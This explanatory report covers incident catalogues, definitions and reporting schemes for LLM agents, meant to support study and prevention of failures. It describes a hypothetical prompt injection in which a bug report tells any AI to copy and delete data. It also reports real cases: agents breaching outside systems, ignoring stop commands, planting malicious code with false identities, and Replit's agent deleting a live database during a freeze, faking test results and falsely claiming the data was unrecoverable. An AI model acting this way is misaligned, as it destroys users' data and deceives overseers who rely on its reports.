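# Shared incident databases and common behavioural standards for LLM agents

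## What counts as an agent, an incident and a standard

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. People use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases. An agent's mistake can delete files, send out private data or reach computers that belong to someone else, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a person acts on it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer was unusable. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

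Industries such as aviation collect reports of accidents and close calls so that operators can learn from each other's problems. A similar system for agents would need shared databases of failures, common names for known weaknesses and written standards of behaviour that apply across products. Its usefulness would depend on how much companies can learn about their own agents from failures in other companies' agents. It would also depend on people agreeing on what "incident" means, because they often use the word differently at present.

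### The parts of an agent

Suppose a developer at an online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs in the shop's software, and the agent has access to the shop's database of customers and orders.

The model is the language model at the centre of an agent. On its own, it has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops, according to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and carries out its actions. When the model requests a database query, the harness runs the query, puts the result into the model's next prompt and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the harness stops it. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop. Hugging Face acknowledges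 that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition, but the wide sense of "harness", meaning everything except the model, is common enough to be safe.

The tools here are a file editor, a command line and a program that sends commands to the database. Permissions determine what the agent can do with them, such as whether it can only read the orders table or can also empty it, and whether it works on a test copy or the live data. The agent may act under the developer's own account or a separate one, which can have quite different permissions.

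The developer is the user, but the agent also reads bug reports that customers submit through a public form. Human oversight is any checking that people do while the agent works. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy an agent exercises at the time of an incident. If the company's design lets the agent run without approval but the developer chooses to approve each database command by hand, an investigator would want to know both facts.

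A deployment is one model in one harness, with particular tools, permissions, data, users and human oversight. Two products that use the same model can behave quite differently, so people can predict little about an agent's behaviour from the model's name alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

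"Agentic AI" is sometimes a synonym for "AI agents" and sometimes a broader term. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments borrow, distinguishes the two. In its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods.

### Incident, near miss, vulnerability and flaw

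Now suppose the developer asks the agent to work through the week's bug reports. In one of them, a stranger has written that any AI reading it should copy the customer table to an outside address and then empty the orders table. The agent obeys. The company's firewall blocks the copy but not the deletion, and because the last backup is a day old, the company loses a day's orders. In a prompt injection like this one, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

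The loss of the orders is an incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definition: an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which harm results, directly or at some remove, from building or using an AI system or from its malfunctioning. The harm has to be one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
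- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Lost orders count as damage to property because the notes to the definition include financial harm under that heading, along with harm to an organisation's reputation.

The blocked copy of the customer table is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD has no separate class for near misses and includes them under "AI hazard", which covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A hazard can therefore exist before anything goes wrong. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete live data is arguably already a hazard. Other bodies define near misses differently. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US guidance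 of October 2026 defines a near miss as an agent nearly breaching its operator's controls, whether or not anyone was at risk of harm.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Here, the vulnerability is that anyone who can fill in the public form can steer an agent with write access to the database. It existed before the stranger's report arrived and will remain after the company restores its backup, unless somebody changes the set-up.

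A flaw is a broader category, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. In practice the word covers any reproducible unwanted behaviour, with or without an attacker. If the agent will empty a live table without asking anyone, that is a flaw, even if it does so because it misread the developer's request.

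The term "flaw" is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what is unwanted. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged that it had found the user a better solution. An airline might well have reported the same behaviour as a flaw.

Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. Their definition of "incident" also includes policy violations, while the OECD's requires harm. If the agent had emptied a table in a test copy of the database, against orders but with nothing lost, Longpre and colleagues would count an incident and the OECD would count a hazard at most. Adding incident counts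 based on the two definitions would therefore combine different kinds of events.

Incidents can also be divided into attacks and malfunctions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes two categories. In the first, the AI system is the object of the incident, as when an attacker compromises it, for example by prompt injection. In the second, the system is the subject, and harm results from misuse or failure without any such compromise. The stranger's bug report belongs to the first category and a misread request to the second, although the company loses the same orders in both cases. NIST planned separate work on each category.

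### Catalogue, registry and standard

The developer's company could now turn to three instruments, and they do different jobs.

An incident catalogue is a collection of records of past events. People use it to find out, for example, that on a certain date a coding agent at a retailer deleted a day's orders after reading a planted instruction.

A vulnerability registry gives each known weakness one identifier, so that the vendor, its customers and the researcher who found the problem know they are discussing the same weakness. The best-known registry is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which covers software. A CVE entry for the example would describe the product and how submitted text can trigger database commands. It would not cover the retailer's losses, and the entry could exist even if nobody had ever lost anything.

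A behavioural standard is a written statement of what an agent should and should not do, meant for more than one deployment. A line in one company's prompt telling its agent to leave the orders table alone is only a local instruction. Ezell and colleagues cite a broader rule, the "instruction hierarchy" that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model following it gives the developer's standing instructions priority over users' messages and text returned by tools. An agent that reliably followed this rule would have read the stranger's sentence as part of a bug report and continued its task.

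People who find a problem often can't tell which reporting system to use. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 of them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University accepts reports of software vulnerabilities, while the form they examined from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is for security incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities. Anthropic's and Google's forms cover only vulnerabilities in their own systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The developer in the example might have to report the same events several times, using different terms each time.

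### Why agents strain older methods

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people on how organisations should respond to AI incidents. In its report on the workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warned that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. There are three main reasons this may happen with agents.

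Harm from an agent arises over a series of steps. The ordered record of what the agent read, produced and did during a task is called a trajectory. With a simpler AI system, an investigator can sometimes point to one input and one bad output. In the example, the agent opened a bug report, mistook a sentence in it for an order, tried a transfer, failed, and ran a delete command. Opening bug reports was its job and deleting rows is an ordinary database operation, so only the sequence shows what went wrong. Anthropic also notes that mistakes can compound from step to step. The result has to be checked separately from the agent's own account, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

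The same input can also lead to different actions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that completes a task in 75% of runs, which will complete it three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, a hundred runs will show the failure about 63% of the time, and an investigator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At that rate, a vendor who tries to reproduce a reported failure ten times and doesn't see it has very little evidence against the report. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop raised the same concern about reproducing incidents.

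Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, point out that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents at run time, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. Because an agent chooses its tools as it runs, a list of the tools it could use doesn't show which ones it used, or with what arguments. Every component may work as its maker intended while the combination causes harm, in which case a registry entry has no obvious product to name.

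Pustozerova and colleagues concede that the differences they find between agents and other AI systems are matters of degree. Ordinary AI systems also interact with their surroundings, and some contain several models. I think these differences still matter a good deal when an investigator has to decide what to save.

### From one event to another deployment

Sharing is worth the trouble only if something learned in one deployment changes what happens in another. That takes a chain of five links:

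1. An event. The retailer's agent empties the orders table.
2. A record. Someone writes down what happened, with enough of the trajectory to explain it.
3. A general description of the failure. Someone restates it without the retailer's particulars: an agent with write access obeyed instructions in text that outsiders can submit.
4. A rule. Agents should treat such text as information only, and should ask a person before deleting data.
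5. A different deployment. A hospital's scheduling agent, with another model in another harness, follows the rule and avoids the failure.

Each link can fail, and the cases that follow test them. An event may go unrecorded because the company doesn't notice it or prefers not to report it. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are likely to be only a subset of incidents worldwide.

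A record may contain too little detail to generalise from. Ezell and colleagues say that public databases usually lack sensitive material, such as the model's written reasoning, that would help explain an incident. Without it, an outsider might not be able to tell whether the retailer's agent obeyed the stranger or misunderstood the developer, and the two call for different remedies. Even when the record is full, it may be unclear whether the incident generalises. Pustozerova and colleagues list how to determine this among the open research questions.

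When a description of behaviour becomes a rule, people can interpret it differently, as with any written instruction. For example, "Ask before deleting data" doesn't specify whether an agent must ask before overwriting a file or clearing a temporary table that turns out to matter. Anthropic warns that two engineers may read the same specification and disagree about edge cases, and recommends a suite of tests to settle what the agent is expected to do.

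The rule then has to work at the hospital too. If the retailer enforces it in the harness by blocking delete commands, the hospital gets no protection until it builds its own block. If the rule is a sentence in a prompt, it works only as well as the hospital's model follows such instructions. The hospital's agent may also have no delete command to block, but still be able to cancel every appointment on the calendar one at a time.

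## Public catalogues: the Agent Incident Ledger and its predecessors

The hospital can learn from the retailer's lost orders only if somebody publishes a record of what happened, which is the purpose of public incident catalogues. The older ones cover every kind of AI, from face recognition to robotaxis, while several that appeared in 2026 cover only agents. One of these, Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger, also tracks how much developers disclosed about each failure.

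### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in late 2018. His slides for the NIST workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), list the words he considered for its entries. "Accident" and "failure" excluded intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" don't name events, and "crash" and "recall" were too specific. He settled on "incident", and the database now lists deepfake scams, invented court citations and disobedient agents in a single numbered series.

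Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it. An incident is a set of reports about the same event under one number. The AI Incident Database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes the tool editors use to avoid duplicates, a neural network that compares a new report with the existing incidents and returns the one closest in meaning. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviewed a little over 750 incidents. In May 2026, when the numbering had just passed 1,470, McGregor counted 6,173 reports, an average of roughly four per incident. By September 2026 the database had reached Incident 1677.

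People and software both classify the incidents, using several taxonomies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate project that uses language models to classify the database's reports under five taxonomies. Because no one manually reviews the tracker's classifications, MIT ran a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers.

It is hard to say how many of the incidents concern agents, because the database has at least two labels with nearly the same meaning, *Agentic AI system* and *AI agent systems*, and a search under one can miss entries under the other. Atherton (2026), the lead editor, provides a better guide in *AI Incident Roundup*, which puts 11 (about 7%) of the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

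Fewer than 11 of the cases involved an agent that went wrong. The group includes an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta alignment director's emails despite her commands to stop, and a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in tokens after a stranger prompted it in Morse code. But it also includes Google's allegation that a scam operation used Gemini to build phishing sites, which could have happened without an agent disobeying anyone. On the other hand, Atherton says that several agent cases from late July missed the cut-off.

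### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor works from news coverage, and software does nearly all of the sorting. The OECD describes the process in these steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events". It passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, based on a summary.
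3. The models then label each article separately. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them replaces it.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels for harm, severity and country, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and a model decides whether to merge any of them.

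The monitor collects articles on an event for four days. According to the OECD, later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a long-running story can produce several entries. In November 2026, for example, the monitor listed the announcement of an Australian AI regulator as an incident because the announcement followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website in June. Earlier coverage of the breach may well have produced a separate entry.

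The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards that month. Many of the hazards have little to do with any failure. One entry covers Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and another covers a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

The monitor's labels don't single out language-model agents either, and the closest is "autonomy level". When Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during an editing task, the monitor's software labelled the event "low-action autonomy", with a human in the loop. It applied "high-action autonomy" to a proposed Bulgarian system for flagging disability decisions for review, which had not yet harmed anyone and isn't obviously an agent. A search for high-autonomy incidents would therefore return the Bulgarian proposal but not the deleted notes.

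### Catalogues limited to agents

Catalogues limited to agent incidents avoid this difficulty, but their maintainers disagree about which events to include. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, collects cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to hide this. The Orca AI Incident Archive, which Mynavi News covered at its launch in *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), is much broader and includes research, policy news and vulnerabilities. According to mrdecentralize's *AI Agent Security Weekly Issue 19* (2026), the security company Cyera reviewed 7,200 public reports and kept business-relevant cases of damage by agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold's ledger as a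 collection of publicly reported cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend.

| Catalogue | Period | Entries | Narrower counts within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca archive (Mynavi News) | December 2024 to September 2026 | 354 | 127 with confirmed damage; 25 runaway agents |
| Cyera's review (mrdecentralize) | September 2023 to May 2026 | 344 | 188 with no outside attacker |
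| METR's catalogue | Collected in 2026 | 44 | 25 with both overreach and deception |
| Manifold's ledger (IT Brew) | July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 | About 14 with the root cause fully disclosed |

Orca and Cyera used quite different rules, so their nearly identical totals are a coincidence. Orca's 354 entries include 70 on policy and 85 on research. Only 25 are relevant to how often agents run out of control, and even these may also fall under other categories, because an entry can have more than one.

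Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sensibly records whether a real party suffered consequences, and separately whether the event was an attack in the wild, a failure with no adversary, a disclosed vulnerability or a researcher's demonstration. Editors must also have retrieved a source and found a sentence in it that confirms the report. Enkrypt AI says that most public lists mix real harm with demonstrations, and that "once mixed the counts mean nothing". That is right for anyone who wants to know how often agents cause harm, though a mixed list can still show what agents can do.

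### Manifold's ledger

Manifold's rule requires that the incident is public, that an agent took a harmful action, and that the operator did not intend it. This excludes cases where criminals direct an agent to attack somebody, since the criminals are the operators and want the result. The rule would therefore exclude Incident 1263, one of the best-known entries in the AI Incident Database, in which a group with suspected links to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage.

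For each incident, the ledger records the time from the agent's first action to the disclosure, how the incident came to light, and which details of the agent's set-up and the root cause became public. Manifold sells security for agents, so it benefits if readers find the results alarming. The figures may still be accurate, but several depend on Manifold's judgement of what counts as "fully" disclosed.

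The median time to disclosure was 70 days. By Manifold's count, a control such as a monitor or a block caught 11 of the 59 incidents, and a later review found 18. Another 16 were discovered after damage had occurred, and outsiders reported 8. Public accounts of the remaining 6 omit how the incidents were discovered.

Controls caught few of the incidents in the ledger, yet METR found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its own catalogue. None of the agents in METR's catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. The difference may arise because companies often don't run the monitoring or don't look at its results in time. Companies may also seldom publish cases where a control stopped an agent before it did any damage, which would make controls look less effective in the ledger than they are.

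The disclosures contain little that another company could use. IT Brew reports that, across the 59 incidents, developers fully disclosed the root cause in 24% and the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold also checked core details of each agent's set-up, including the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and the reasoning settings. Developers had not fully disclosed 92% of these details.

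Press and legal accounts of what developers disclosed support the finding of long delays. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives three examples. Anthropic said that a fabricated tip, which one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The three intervals differ. Anthropic's ends at detection, OpenAI's when the victim was told, and Google's at confirmation, and only Google's resembles Manifold's measure.

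Evidence can be lost during such delays. TechRadar's columnist says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An Australian agency with that policy would have had six days left to save its records when OpenAI contacted it.

The causes are harder to confirm than the dates. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* says that Anthropic's agents "escaped a testing environment" and accessed the systems of three organisations. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The remedy depends on which account is right, since an escape would call for stronger isolation and a misunderstanding for checking the connection before the test begins.

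The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar-looking case in July. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says the agents in these tests did not break out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment). AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had no purpose-built real-time monitoring. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that companies will choose the wrong remedy if they treat the summer's cases as one kind of failure. A ledger entry that records only "sandbox escape" makes this mistake more likely.

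### What a rise in entries can mean

Developers and others disclosed 42 of Manifold's 59 incidents from July 2026 onwards, or about ten a month, compared with one or two a month over the previous year. This rise in disclosures does not by itself show that agents suddenly became much more dangerous in the summer.

Some of the increase comes from incidents disclosed in batches. Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations together, for example, and a developer that reviews old logs can publish months of incidents in one day. The disclosure date is also a poor indicator of when an incident happened, since half of the incidents took 70 days or more to become public.

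The true median delay is probably longer than 70 days. IT Brew's figures are from 30 October, so they include incidents that began after 21 August only if disclosure took less than 70 days. Missing the slower disclosures lowers the median and makes the most recent incidents look rarer than they were. The general catalogues have the same problem. Our World in Data, which charts the AI Incident Database by year in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), warns that the numbers for past years keep changing.

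Editors' choices also affect the totals. The 148 new incidents for May to July are 37% more than the 108 that an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* recorded for November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton had become interested in AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents come from Kosovo. Others in the batch date from as far back as 2020. He tells readers not to interpret such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

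Disclosure habits can distort comparisons between companies even more. METR took 21 of its 44 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A reader who ranked the companies by these numbers would penalise Anthropic for publishing more. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

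A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Let *E* be the amount of agent use, *r* the number of incidents per unit of use, and *d* the share of incidents that become public and enter the catalogue. The expected number of entries is

*N* = *E* × *r* × *d*.

Suppose that agent use doubles, the incident rate halves, and incidents become three times as likely to be disclosed. The number of entries, *N*, would triple (2 × ½ × 3 = 3). Because a catalogue shows only *N*, readers could not tell from it that agents had become safer.

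McGregor makes the same distinction with self-driving cars, which are becoming more common and also safer per mile. Distance is a reasonable unit of exposure for cars. The obvious equivalent for agents is agent-hours, the total time agents spend working, but nobody publishes this figure. Even agent-hours would be a rough measure, because an hour spent summarising documents carries much less risk than an hour with write access to a live database. Enkrypt AI acknowledges that its registry has no base rates for deployment.

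The OECD has tried a different denominator, the volume of AI news. It observes that incidents seem to have received more attention recently but have fallen as a share of all AI coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks the share of coverage that goes to each of 14 themes. These shares are useful for studying what journalists write about, but they can fall when a company launches a popular product, even if people are no safer.

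Incident rates can be calculated for tests because the number of runs is known. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AISI found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of its 122 runs, about 8%. But AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the agents' maximum capabilities, and Eurasia Review rightly cautions against treating this as a failure rate for commercial products. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses publicly available evidence because behaviour in evaluations may not occur in real use. The available rates therefore come from unusual conditions, while the evidence from ordinary use consists of incident counts with no known total to divide them by.

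Even the counts depend on what is treated as one incident. AISI's case could be counted as one report, 10 runs or the 19 unauthorised actions that investigators identified. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which SC Media says involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days, is normally counted as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for an Anthropic report that describes extortion of at least 17 organisations, fraudulent job applications by North Korean operatives and the sale of ransomware.

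The TechRadar columnist gives two totals for unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation. He says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of such actions between July and October 2026, while his own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances is "most likely over 80". The totals are compatible if one account can describe several instances, but he doesn't explain how he counted, so nobody else can check the larger figure. Someone who took 30 from one article and 80 from a later one would mistake the difference for an increase in incidents.

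### Whether catalogues prevent repeated failures

The main argument for keeping catalogues holds despite these limitations. One well-described case of an agent obeying planted instructions is enough to suggest that a company test its own agent for the same failure, even if nobody knows how often it happens. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no collective memory of failures, and that aviation became safe by analysing and archiving its accidents. On this view, even a catalogue with many gaps is better than having every product team start from nothing.

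The argument depends more on detail than on coverage, and Manifold found that detail missing. Aviation investigators can also examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, whereas the editors of AI catalogues mostly have press reports. McGregor acknowledges that companies have not contributed as he had hoped. A written record of harm can become evidence against a company in court, so the people who best understand a failure have a reason to avoid documenting it.

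There is little evidence that a catalogue has prevented a failure. McGregor points out that the *Guardian* used the database's analysis in its reporting on deepfake fraud and that the OECD based its reporting framework on work the project contributed to. He also says that thousands of researchers, educators and engineers have built better and safer systems with the project's help, but he doesn't name a failure that any of them avoided.

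The nearest thing to preventive use is a tool from Trustible, a company that helps businesses manage their use of AI. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains how it finds past incidents relevant to a planned deployment. Searching by product name works badly because a popular model has incidents from many unrelated uses, and a relevant incident may involve a different model. Trustible instead has a language model write a short statement of what each system in the database was for, as someone might have written it before the incident. The tool writes a similar statement for the customer's planned system, converts the statements into numerical representations of their meaning, and looks for the closest matches. A company planning a coding assistant could then find out that someone else's assistant had produced unlicensed code.

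Kornilova and colleagues caution that the database favours events that attracted attention from journalists or academics, so finding no match doesn't mean a deployment is safe. They also caution that the language model may misdescribe what a system was for. Trustible sponsors the database but didn't pay for the article. The article explains a plausible method but reports no customer that changed its plans because of a match.

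This tool would have difficulty with agents because it compares intended uses. Fixing an online shop's software has little in common with scheduling hospital patients, so the hospital might never see the shop's incident, even though both agents read text from strangers and can change live records.

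## What an incident report must contain: the Replit database deletion

Someone can warn a hospital about a failure at a shop only if they know why the shop's agent failed, and press reports rarely establish that. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. The customer posted about it as it happened, Replit's chief executive replied in public, and journalists reproduced the agent's messages. The cause is still uncertain because the records needed to determine it never became public.

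### The deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice users call "vibe coding". Its agent writes the code, runs commands and works with the app's database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses, was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts.

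The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that, before the deletion, the agent had hidden bugs with fake data and reports and misreported a test. He had also told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, but when he returned to the project, the records were gone.

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the customer's account. After more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces messages in which the agent said it had run "npm run db:push" without permission. Commands of this kind change a database's structure to match the app's code, and they can destroy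 data in the process. The freeze was a line in one of the project's text files that forbade any changes without explicit permission.

The agent then said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases, but Lemkin found that the rollback worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that he called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He also said that backups existed and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem (a written inquiry into the failure). Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem.

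Lemkin had not realised that his app used a single database for both development and live data. Replit began to separate the two within days. According to its later documentation, *Development and production*, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy for most apps.

The accounts conflict on several points. LatestLY credits Lemkin's team with restoring the data, while a Fast Company article, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze. The Register, however, prints his remark about them just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so he may have been telling it not to invent data. SaaStr's reading is probably right, since it is Lemkin's own company, but a log of his messages would settle the question. The AI Incident Database's *Replit*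 page dates the incident to 18 July, but in a post that day Lemkin wrote that the deletion happened at the end of "yesterday".

### Which evidence reveals which cause

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to organise the investigation of such an event. They borrow from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from a company's practices down to one person's mistake. Their framework has three groups of causes:

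- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the feedback and methods its developer used in training, the system prompt and the harness.
- Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task, such as how the user worded it, how the tools behaved and what information the agent could reach.
- Cognitive errors are faults in the steps between reading an input and acting on it. The agent may overlook something, misjudge what it means, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

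"Cognitive" here describes the agent's visible output, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. They also accept that the groups overlap. For example, the shared database at Replit was a system factor because it was part of the platform's design, but it was also a condition of Lemkin's project. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a cause in whichever group best helps people find a remedy.

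Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart. Activity logs record every input and output of the model and the harness, with timestamps. System documentation and access cover the model's version and settings, the system's change history and, in serious cases, the ability to rerun the system. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent asked it to do, and its state before, during and after.

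Ezell and colleagues match each item to the causes it can reveal. The user's prompts can reveal contextual factors, and logs from the harness can reveal system factors. Cognitive errors are harder to establish because the only direct evidence of them is the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, their timestamps, and whatever an investigator needs to rerun the event. Complete documentation of the product and its tools would therefore not show whether an agent had overlooked an instruction or disregarded it.

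Much of this material is sensitive, so under the proposal the report would contain only the exact version of the model and system, links to public documentation, a basic description of the tools and a redacted activity log. The company would keep the complete logs, the details of each tool call and a record of changes to the training and the harness, and would give them to investigators on request.

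Developers may need the record of changes as much as outsiders do. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. Nobody could form that hypothesis without a dated list of the changes.

### Additional evidence for attacks

The public accounts don't suggest that anyone attacked Lemkin's database, but an investigator needs the right evidence to rule out an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues designed their scheme for cases in which someone has compromised an agent. It has 17 elements, several of which the older framework doesn't list separately.

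An agent that keeps notes between sessions can act in June on a false note that an attacker planted in March, so the record should show everything the agent read from memory or wrote to it. The investigator needs a full copy of any source the agent can alter, but only a version number for sources it can't.

An incident report should have separate entries for how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had in practice. Two months after the deletion, Replit introduced a setting with four levels of autonomy. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025) describes the levels, which range from "Low", where the agent only works through a list of tasks, to "Max", where it plans entirely by itself. A report could give the level as the first entry, but it would still need a log of approvals to show whether a person had agreed to a particular command.

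Tools also have two entries, one for the tools available to the agent and one for the tools it used, including their arguments and responses. The distinction matters because an agent can do damage by giving a harmless tool the wrong arguments, and a compromised tool can mislead an agent that is working properly.

Two more elements show who was responsible for an action. The delegation chain lists the person or agent that began the task and every agent that passed it on. The identity entry gives the account used for each tool call. If an agent deletes records while logged in as the user, the database's log will show the user's account, and an investigator with only that log may wrongly blame the user.

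Under the scheme, when several agents work together, the incident report should include the messages between them and describe both how they were designed to be arranged and how they were arranged at run time.

Ezell and colleagues want to explain why an agent did harm so that somebody can correct the cause, while Pustozerova and colleagues want to find out where a breach began and which component spread it. An attacker may try to destroy the evidence, and planted text may exist only while the agent is running, so Pustozerova and colleagues want the model's full input kept in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. They describe the older framework as one for non-security incidents. That is a little unfair, since Ezell and colleagues discuss prompt injection throughout, but their framework does give less help in tracing an attacker.

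Neither paper tests whether investigators reach better diagnoses with its list than without it. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open which of their elements should be compulsory, and a small company asked to fill in 17 fields may well complete only the easy ones.

### The Replit record, field by field

A useful report would need to name the models underneath Replit's agent. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events.

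The table below combines fields from both schemes. The third column is an inference from how such platforms usually work, and Replit may not have kept everything it lists.

| Field | Public | What a company could supply | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | Lemkin's posts and screenshots; the line in the project file | The whole conversation, with times | Conversation that the rollback discarded |
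| Model's input and reasoning | Explanations the agent gave afterwards | The input and reasoning just before the command | Both, if the harness did not store them |
| Tool use | One command and one result, as the agent reported them | Every command with its arguments and output | Output that appeared only during the session |
| State of the database | Totals that the agent reported | Database logs and dated backups | The exact state between two backups |
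| Model and harness | Two model names; one database for development and live data | Exact versions, settings, system prompt and history of changes | The means to rerun withdrawn versions |
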